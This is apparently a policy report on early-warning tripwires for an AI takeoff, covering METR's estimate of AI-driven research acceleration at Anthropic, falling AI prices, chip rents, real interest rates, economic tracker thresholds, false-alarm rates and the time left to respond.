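METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more.

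The 80% figure shows that the threshold is ambiguous. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7, which falls short of a threshold that requires AI by itself to double the rate of progress. As Cotra paraphrases the rule, however, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible explanation. It looks to Cotra as though Anthropic has already met both conditions.

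A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates it in three steps:

1. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each supplied half of past growth, and compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
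2. If labour and experiments matter equally to efficiency, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in efficiency, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for October is ten times.

Anthropic staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. The match with Cotra's guess only weakly supports that guess, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and the second step depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If that step used Kwa's exponent of 0.55 for labour, its range would be 3.5 to 7.4.

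Even the lower figures suggest that this tripwire goes off late, because researchers would already be several times as productive by the time overall progress doubled. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding is a very strong assumption, but an early-warning threshold should leave enough time even if it holds.

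### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR's staff disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help rivals speed up their own work.

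The reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help competitors do the same and could make a software intelligence explosion more likely. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

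The redactions are especially damaging because the estimate is so close to the threshold. Outsiders can see the index results, which are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. They cannot see most of the evidence that led METR to a figure near two, its reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI, or its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

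METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted material and whether the redactions affected a finding. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see where the gaps are. Anthropic's competitors have published nothing comparable, and outsiders cannot tell whether those companies have crossed the same threshold.

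### A six-week delay

Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment about two days later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

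The delay may have very little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's minimum length. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin the January run with better methods than it had in November. The extra weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to fix security problems it would otherwise have left in place.

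Amodei also announced an experiment that targets the feedback loop more directly. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model arrived every two months, the company would be unable to use its best model for this research nearly a quarter of the time. It could still use the previous model during the wait, so research would slow by less than that.

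## Falling prices and interest rates

AI companies can keep their research records private, but they have to tell customers what they charge. Anyone can look up those prices, along with the rent for an AI chip and the yield on a government bond. All of them would probably change in a takeoff, but they also change for ordinary reasons, and falling prices are especially easy to misread.

### Cheap goods in an unchanged economy

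A price usually collapses because something has become cheap to make, and the rest of the economy may change little. Transistors, solar modules and lithium-ion batteries all became more than 99% cheaper over thirty years, according to *Economic AI*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco. The cost of sequencing DNA fell that far in one decade, from 2003 to 2013.

The price of AI is falling even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this decline with those of earlier technologies. The table converts the paper's comparisons into annual rates, assuming that they are based on compound rates of decline.

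| Technology | Average fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 47% |
| Computing | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% |

These rates are a poor guide to how much each technology changed the economy. Electricity transformed factories and homes even though its price fell the most slowly. The price of gene sequencing fell much faster, but most people have never bought it. A tripwire for economic transformation that went off whenever a price fell by 40% in a year would have been set off by gene sequencing. Our World in Data's *Costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) has enough history for a government to check how often any such threshold would have given a false alarm.

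### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman calculated the 13-fold figure by looking for the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

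Prices fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, than for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. They also fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, which slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. An index that keeps adding newly reached scores will therefore fall faster than one that tracks only old ones.

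In March 2025, Epoch AI published a similar study of six tests. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest trends were recent and covered short periods. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o's performance on one mathematics test fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) between May and December 2024. That is a 62-fold fall in seven months, or more than 1,000-fold a year if it had continued.

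The earlier study found a median 50-fold fall in the price per token, leaving out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The later study included those models and found a 13-fold fall in the cost per question. Because the studies measured different things, the smaller figure does not show that progress slowed.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. Cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. Only the algorithmic part bears directly on a software intelligence explosion, and a price war could double the overall rate without any change in that part.

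### Seven per cent or ninety-two

National statisticians often track prices by following the same product from month to month. This works badly for AI because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model, and instead release a better one at a similar price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares this approach with one that estimates each model's capability from its test scores, then calculates how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale.

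| Method | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Follow each model's own list price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |
| Adjust every model's price for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| The same, without six suspect tests | January 2025 to July 2026 | 29% |
| Find the cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 92% |

The first method misses most of the improvement. The last tracks only the cheapest models, which is useful for estimating what AI could replace at the lowest cost, but many customers buy other models. The 40% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

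Half of the fall that Zhu measured came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the price data, up to a month after their release. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. A monthly tripwire could have gone off in September 2025 because a few cheap models had entered the data, and then not gone off while AI companies were reporting much faster research.

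The six suspect tests gave inconsistent results for models released in different years, possibly because some developers had trained on the questions. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them, which a price index depends on. Under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated rate of price decline fell by more than half.

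Two tests of the same subject can also show different rates of price decline. *The Price of Progress* cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. The estimated rate depends on the statistical method used to fit the trend, too. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* calculates halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months for the same coding test using different methods. Over a year, these imply falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold.

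### Long answers, human checks and investors' money

Reasoning models can make AI look cheaper than it is, because the price per token can fall while the price per answer rises. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens. The answer costs one cent. If its successor costs $5 per million tokens but uses 10,000 tokens to answer the same question, the answer costs five cents.

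Measuring the cost of a completed task avoids this problem, but the evidence is more limited. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen. This result is weak because it applies token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to every earlier month. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which follows the cheapest models, reports that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much per task as a year earlier.

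Either way, the customer may have other costs. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts and for the person who approves the work. If that person's time costs $5 and a 725-fold improvement in the AI cuts its cost from 30 cents to almost nothing, the total falls by only 6%, which a buyer would barely notice.

Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall came from investors covering AI companies' losses. Suppose an answer costs $2 to produce and sells for $2. A year later it costs $1 to produce, but the company charges 50 cents to win customers. The price has fallen fourfold, but the cost only twofold. If investors then stop covering the loss, the price doubles with no change in technology. Epoch AI's 2025 study found no clear evidence that thinner profit margins explained the falls it measured. Measured falls can also be too small,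 because list prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

### Wills, software and salaries

A fall in the price of AI matters more to the wider economy if it also lowers other prices. Legal documents are one of the better examples. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* reports that the price of a basic will dropped from $400 to $150 over thirty years, and that AI can now draft one for about 50 cents. Yet the official US consumer price index for legal services rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and September 2024.

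This is partly because lawyers' pay rose and the index makes little allowance for their productivity. AI could widen the gap. Suppose a firm does eight simple wills at $150 each and two complicated ones at $1,000 each, for an average price of $320. If clients start using AI for all the simple ones, the firm's average price rises to $1,000, although it has not raised its fees. An index that followed each kind of will separately would show no change, because it would still measure only lawyers' fees.

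In programming, the gap between AI and human prices is already large. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI can do, for 30 cents, some coding tasks that would take a person an hour and cost $30. This does not show that finished software has become 100 times cheaper, because someone still has to decide what to build and fix what goes wrong.

Similarly, even if AI cut the cost of finding a promising molecule by 99%, a new medicine would still have to go through trials in patients. Manufactured goods might even become more expensive at first, as Binder expects, because investors would compete for machines and materials.

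Pay is an alternative measure where prices are hard to observe, but average pay, like the average price of a will, can rise just because the mix changes. If a company has six junior employees on $50,000 and four senior ones on $120,000, average pay is $78,000. If AI replaces three of the juniors, the average rises to $90,000 even though nobody has had a raise. Total pay is more useful, and it falls by 19%. SemiAnalysis reports this pattern in the sectors most exposed to AI, where employment has fallen relative to the rest of the economy while pay has risen. It also says that most of its evidence so far is of AI helping workers, not replacing them.

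### When people buy more and when they don't

Spending is price times quantity, so an industry whose prices are falling can be either booming or disappearing. The examples below use prices from SemiAnalysis and made-up quantities. A consulting firm used to commission ten literature reviews a year. Now that reviews are nearly free, each of its thousand employees runs one before each of forty meetings a year, for a total of 40,000. The same firm needs only one human resources service, however cheap it gets, so its spending on that service falls with the price.

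| | Literature reviews | Human resources service |
|---|---|---|
| Price before | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Price after | $2 | $10 |
| Quantity before | 10 | 1 |
| Quantity after | 40,000 | 1 |
| Spending before | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Spending after | $80,000 | $10 |

Spending on literature reviews quadruples because their quantity rises by a larger factor than their price falls. Spending on human resources almost disappears, and goods for which this happens lose their weight in GDP. SemiAnalysis says GDP would shrink by $9,990 in the human resources case. That seems wrong for a service that one business buys from another, because the buyer's profit would rise by the same amount unless the buyer cut its own prices.

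As with the literature reviews, spending on AI has so far risen as prices have fallen. Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If prices fell 13-fold in 2025, customers bought about 61 times as much AI that year. If prices fell by only 40%, they bought about 8 times as much. Either would be a boom, but whether it triggered a policy with a threshold of 20-fold growth would depend on which price index the government had chosen.

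A price may also stay high after production has become cheap. If one AI company dominated human resources services, it could charge $10,000 for a service that cost it $10. The change would not appear in a price index, but it would be clearly visible in the company's profit margin and in job losses.

### Chips that become more expensive

The rent for a chip could rise in a takeoff even as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and completes 1,000 tasks in that time, so each task costs 0.2 cents. Better software then lets the same chip complete 10,000 tasks an hour. Companies want more chips because each one now earns more, and the rent doubles to $4. Each task now costs 0.04 cents, a fifth of its old price.

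Todd argues that the rent on an AI chip should move towards the value of the work one more chip could do. An H100 rents for around $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Todd calculates that all the world's chips could run only about 100 million such workers. American office workers earn about $50 an hour. If AI could fully replace them within four years, there would be too few chips to meet the demand, and rents could rise to something like the human wage.

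Compute prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year. In the spring of 2026, Todd reported that they had risen by 30% in four months, which put them almost 50% above the old trend. At that pace, the rent for an H100 would rise from $2 to $50 an hour in about four years.

Rents are easier to interpret alongside the price of a fixed AI task.

| Price of a fixed task | Rent for the same chip | Likely cause |
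|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | New chips are better, or supply has outgrown demand |
| Falls | Rises | Software makes each chip more useful, and supply cannot keep up |
| Rises | Rises | Chips are scarce for some other reason |
| Rises | Falls | AI companies are raising their profit margins |

The second row is the worrying one, but it can have a harmless cause. A popular product could raise demand for chips while software improved at its usual pace, and Todd suggests that Anthropic's coding tools may have done this. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing fourfold a year. Demand on that scale could push up rents without a software explosion.

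Unlike most evidence of a software explosion, a rise in chip rents could be visible even if the company responsible kept its breakthrough secret. A company that suddenly had much better automated researchers would want more chips to run them on, and its bids could raise the market price. The signal would be weaker if the company owned its chips or had already leased enough, as the largest developers may have.

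### A basket of fixed jobs

A statistical office could avoid many of these problems by commissioning the same jobs every month and recording what it paid.

| Item | Job to price | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A 5,000-word contract, ready to sign | Translators' hours and total pay |
| Programming | A new feature that passes hidden tests | Time spent on human review |
| Illustration | A picture made to a fixed brief, with commercial rights | Number of commissions |
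| Customer support | A billing complaint resolved in one contact | Staff numbers and repeat complaints |
| Drug candidates | A molecule that passes a fixed set of laboratory tests | How many later succeed in patients |
| Manufactured goods | A standard electric motor | Labour hours and profit margins |

The price should cover the whole job, including failed attempts and human checks, and the office should pay whoever offers acceptable work at the lowest price, whether a person or a machine. It would need to keep the details of the jobs secret and replace some of the jobs each year. The old and new jobs would need to overlap so that a change of task did not look like a change in price. Data on suppliers' costs would help the office identify subsidies, though it would probably need legal powers to collect that data.

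The office should publish each series separately, alongside total spending on it, because an average would hide the difference between one product becoming free and many products becoming cheaper together. It should also publish the rental price of one fixed type of chip, and keep pricing each job even after spending on it has dwindled. Tracking prices for a few services that AI barely affects, such as haircuts, would help separate AI's influence from general inflation.

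Broad price falls would be much better evidence of a transformation than a fall in the price of AI alone. They would come later, since businesses have to adopt the technology first. Financial markets might react sooner.

### Saving less for a richer future

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, because an extra thousand dollars will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both beliefs would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version of their argument,

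r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience and rises with the risk of extinction. The term σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, consumption growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 1% but people see a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 7%. Economists usually set σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2. Even with σ at 2, growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%, far above normal for a rich country.

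Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a blog post, where they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were making an enormous mistake.

Third, investors may consider a takeoff possible but unlikely. Suppose consumption grows by 1% a year for the next five years, then by either 1% or 30% a year for another five. With the same ρ and σ, the yield on a ten-year bond depends on the probability of 30% growth as follows.

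| Probability of a takeoff after five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

The yield rises slowly at first because bonds are most valuable to people if they stay poor. Chow and colleagues make the same point about uncertain growth in general. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect a takeoff soon, but investors may still consider one possible. A government that wanted to act when investors put the probability of a takeoff at 10% would have to detect a rise in yields of less than one percentage point.

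The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US bonds averaged about 2% in 2025. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described real rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Such rates would be consistent with investors seeing a small chance of an AI takeoff, or not considering one at all.

### Evidence from bonds, and other reasons for high rates

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real yields were higher, GDP tended to grow faster over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. These observations overlap heavily, since the ten years after 2000 and the ten years after 2001 have nine years in common. Chow and colleagues therefore also used professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to rise when forecasters expect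 more growth. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing by close to 30% a year, so applying it to a takeoff requires a large extrapolation.

There are also theoretical reasons why rates might stay low. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that the kind of growth matters. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, extra money may be as valuable to them in the future as it is now, so they will still want to save. The same is true if people care only about having more than their neighbours. Someone who expects AI to enrich others but take their own job may even save more. A risk of extinction would still raise rates in the first two cases.

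High rates have many other possible causes. Between 2021 and 2023, the ten-year real yield in the United States rose by more than three percentage points while central banks fought inflation. Yields can also rise when governments borrow heavily, or when investors who expect good profits but no takeoff rush to finance data centres. Inflation-protected bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary ones, so their yields can jump in a financial panic.

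Central banks have less influence over longer-term bond yields, but they still have some. Share prices would not be a better choice, because investors who expect rapid growth could anticipate higher company profits but also pay less today for profits far in the future, while fear of extinction would lower share prices.

Bond yields also reflect only what investors know. If a company kept a software explosion secret, yields would not respond until the news got out. A large and lasting rise in long-term real rates would be worth investigating at once, but a government would need other evidence to tell whether AI had caused it.

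## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

Interest rates, chip rents and electricity use all move for ordinary reasons, so a tripwire needs a rule for deciding when a movement is unusual. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes one that applies the same test to twelve series every month. The test is explicit enough that we can estimate how often it would give a false alarm.

### Nordhaus's six tests

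The tracker grew out of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), which looked for signs that information technology was about to push economic growth past a point where it would keep accelerating. Nordhaus proposed six:

1. Capital can easily replace labour.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital takes a rising share of income.
4. Capital is growing faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
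5. Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital.
6. A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

If machines can easily replace workers and keep improving, firms use more of them and capital's share of income rises. Growth then depends less on the supply of people and more on machines, which an economy can produce. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near".

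The Lab kept the second, third and fifth tests. It dropped the first as too hard to estimate, the fourth as ambiguous, and the sixth because nobody regularly publishes figures for growth that the official accounts leave out. The Lab hopes to add the sixth later using GDP-B surveys. Until it does, the tracker will miss that growth, as real GDP does.

The Lab split information capital into three series and added seven others. These were its ratings in July 2026:

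| Series | From the national accounts? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Yes | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Yes | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Yes | Neutral |
| Capital share of income | Yes | Strong |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Yes | Neutral |
| Supply-chain capital share, highest industry | Yes | Neutral |
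| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Yes | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Yes | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business fixed assets | Yes | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | No | Mild |
| Primary energy consumption growth | No | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | No | Mild |

Only three of the twelve series do not rely on the national accounts, and none of those three has a strong rating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab changed its rating for one of them, real interest rates, from neutral in June to mild in July without changing its written description of the evidence.

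### How a trend becomes strong evidence

The Lab rates each series in five steps:

1. It converts shares to log-odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), because a share cannot rise above 100% but a growth rate has no such ceiling.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long the series tends to stay away from that trend after a shock.
3. It simulates many artificial histories with the same properties and refits the trend to each, to allow for error in the original estimate.
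4. It simulates what the series might have done after 2019 if it had fluctuated around its 2010 trend level.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence, and anything higher is strong.

The fourth step explains both of the strong ratings. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since 1997, and its usual deviation from trend is one point. The 80th percentile is then about 0.84 points above the 2010 level, and the 95th about 1.64 points above it. If the trend continues, the share passes the 80th percentile in 2014 and the 95th in 2018. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level, well into the strong category, although the trend has not changed since 1997.

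Both strong series have simply kept rising, which the Lab deliberately counts as evidence. But a tripwire has to detect a change, so it should compare each series with a continuation of its old trend. That comparison could miss a transformation that had been going on steadily since the 1990s.

### Twelve chances to be wrong

Leave the trends aside and suppose that each series has exactly a 5% chance of passing its 95th percentile when nothing unusual is happening. If the series are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

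1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

A government that responded whenever any series reached "strong" would therefore be acting on a signal little better than a coin toss. In practice the series are not independent, because output growth feeds into both measures of productivity growth and software appears in two of the shares. The table shows the result if the twelve series formed three groups of four and the series within each group always moved together.

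| Series past the 95th percentile by chance | All twelve independent | Three groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 46% | 14% |
| At least two | 12% | 14% |
| At least three | 2% | 14% |

Correlation between the series makes false alarms rarer but much more convincing, because several series go off together. An official who believed they were independent would see four strong ratings and rule out chance, even though a single chance event had produced all four.

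The July ratings need the same caution. Six of the twelve series were at or above the 80th percentile, while chance alone would put two or three there. If the series were independent, six or more would reach that level by chance only about 2% of the time. But the trend explains two of the six, and three of the six measure some form of information capital.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each series gives roughly one independent reading a year, a single series has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. With twelve independent series, at least one is practically certain. Raising each cut-off to the 99.6th percentile would bring the combined yearly risk back to 5%, but estimating that percentile from 23 years of data depends heavily on assumptions about how rare events are distributed.

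### What an alarm is worth

Suppose policymakers put the chance that a takeoff has begun at 5%. Their tripwire detects 80% of takeoffs and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. In 2,000 such situations, there would be 100 takeoffs, and the tripwire would detect 80 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the 1,900 situations without a takeoff. So 80 of the 175 alarms, or about 46%, would be real. If the tripwire did not go off, the probability of a takeoff would fall from 5% to about 1%.

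The result depends heavily on the starting estimate and the rate of false alarms.

| Probability of a takeoff before the alarm | After an alarm, with 5% false alarms | After an alarm, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 81% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |

An alarm that went off whenever any one of twelve independent series was strong would be far weaker evidence of a takeoff. Even if it never missed one, it would raise an estimated 5% probability of takeoff only to about 10%.

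Whether 46% is high enough to act on depends on what each mistake costs. Acting makes sense when the probability of a takeoff is above

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

If failing to act would do ten times as much harm as acting needlessly, the break-even probability is 9%, and the alarm easily justifies a response. The break-even probability rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and the alarm then falls just short of justifying a response. The same reading can therefore justify an inspection but not a shutdown.

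The 5% false-alarm rate can be checked against history, but economists have to rely on models for the 80% detection rate because no AI takeoff has happened yet. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP then grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If capital receives the rest, its share is 55%, so a basic income that started at a capital share of 80% would still not have begun.

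Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, too little for any sensible threshold to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. A threshold can also be crossed for reasons other than AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

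### The Sahm rule and its 2024 alarm

Recession forecasters have tested thresholds on real events for decades. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions began, and it waits until it is sure. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, calculates that the committee has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they started. For the Great Recession, the delay was 11 months.

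The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster rule in 2019:

Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over three months − lowest such average in the past twelve months.

When the indicator reaches 0.5 percentage points, a recession has probably started. Michaillat and Saez (2024) found in *Has the Recession Started?* that this rule detected all nine US recessions from 1960 to 2022, with no false alarms and an average delay of 2.1 months.

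*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) reports US false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959, and finds that the rule does less well in Japan, where it identified only 4 of 11 recessions. A threshold that suits one country's labour market may be useless in another's, which matters for any international agreement that uses a single threshold.

US unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). The July figure, released on 2 August, pushed the Sahm rule indicator past its threshold. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm was unconvinced by the signal. A few days earlier, Fortune (2024) had reported her view that immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic were inflating it. Unemployment can rise because more people are looking for work, even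 if employers are not cutting jobs. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that employment was still growing, whereas it usually falls in a recession.

The July crossing also depended on rounding. Michaillat and Saez calculate that the indicator was 0.53 using the published unemployment rate, which is rounded to one decimal place, but 0.49 using the unrounded rate. The unrounded version crossed the threshold a month later, at 0.54. No recession followed. The false alarm came from a temporary change in the link between unemployment and recessions, not from manipulated data or an arithmetic error.

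### Speed, certainty and two thresholds

Michaillat and Saez had looked for a faster rule by adding job vacancies, which fall in recessions. They measured how far vacancies had dropped from their recent peak, and used the smaller of that drop and the rise in unemployment. Because both had to move, a random blip in one series could no longer trigger the alarm, so they could lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 points. In their 2024 draft, this cut the average delay from 2.1 months to 0.8. Requiring two indicators to agree can therefore make an alarm faster. But the new rule did not prevent the false alarm. With data for August 2024, it gave a 48% probability of a recession.

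That probability came from a second threshold. The lower threshold is the highest value the indicator has reached without a recession, and the upper one is the lowest peak it has reached during a recession. Between them, the probability rises steadily from zero to 100%. A band like this would suit a measurement such as METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's research speed-up, whose interval includes the threshold of two. But for takeoffs, we can set only the lower threshold from past data, because no takeoff has happened yet.

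Michaillat later built 95,832 indicators from the same two series. Only 1,028 identified all fifteen recessions since 1929 without a mistake, and none of the 4,356 that used unemployment alone did. Michaillat then tested ways of choosing among the perfect indicators on recessions not used to make the choice. Choosing the indicators that warned earliest worked worst. An indicator that was quick in every past recession may have fitted chance features of those recessions.

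On average, the best procedure gave its first warning 1.2 months after a recession began and signaled one with certainty after 4.8 months. It misclassified the 2023–2024 slowdown as a recession even though there were fifteen past recessions to calibrate it on, whereas a takeoff alarm would have no past cases.

Employ America, a think tank, argues that rules designed to avoid false alarms are better for responding to a recession than for preventing one, because some risk of recession always remains below the threshold. A central bank can still do some good by cutting interest rates after a recession has begun. Regulators who wait until a software intelligence explosion has begun may be too late, which is a reason to accept more false alarms.

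### How much time a response needs

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. This estimate depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the ratio of λ to β. λ measures how much faster software improves when research effort grows, and β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the software gets better. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, while if r is below 1, progress slows.

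The central estimates, averaged across three areas of AI research, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

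The same assumptions give a simple formula for the time at which progress reaches any given speed:

months since full automation ≈ 19 × (1 − 1 ÷ speed).

| Speed of progress | Months since full automation | Months left until tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 times | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 17.1 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, a threshold at five times the old speed would be almost worthless, especially if progress had to stay that fast for several months, as OpenAI's "Critical" level requires. In that case, progress would reach ten times the old speed before the waiting period ended. A threshold at double speed leaves seven to eight months. If companies report quarterly, a regulator could wait three months for a report and another month for the company to compile it. Two months of auditing and one month to implement a response would use nearly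 all the remaining time.

The timetable could be much too fast. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. At 19 months the formula gives infinite speed, which is impossible, and Chan and colleagues warn that such models break down at extreme values.

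It could also be too slow. Most estimates of r omit improvements made after pre-training, and the cost of running models may be falling faster than the cost of training them. If the first doubling took half as long, every time in the table would halve. It is safest to set the tripwire before full automation, when AI does perhaps a quarter or half of the research, because the 17 months would not yet have begun.

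Smoothing and publication delays can also use up this time. Suppose a series jumps by three times its usual deviation and stays there. A one-year average like the Lab's would take about seven months to pass the 95th percentile, and publication might add another two months. A rule that required two quarters of fast GDP growth would also take seven months, even if growth responded at once.

### Which indicator for which takeoff

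The table shows the delay in each indicator for the three kinds of transformation. The delay is the time between a change happening and officials being able to see it, so it excludes the time AI takes to cause the change.

| Indicator | Delay | Software intelligence explosion | Industrial takeoff | Broad replacement of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company records of automated research | Days for the company, months for others | Strong, early | None | None |
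| Compute needed for a fixed test score | Weeks, if companies report it | Strong, early | None | None |
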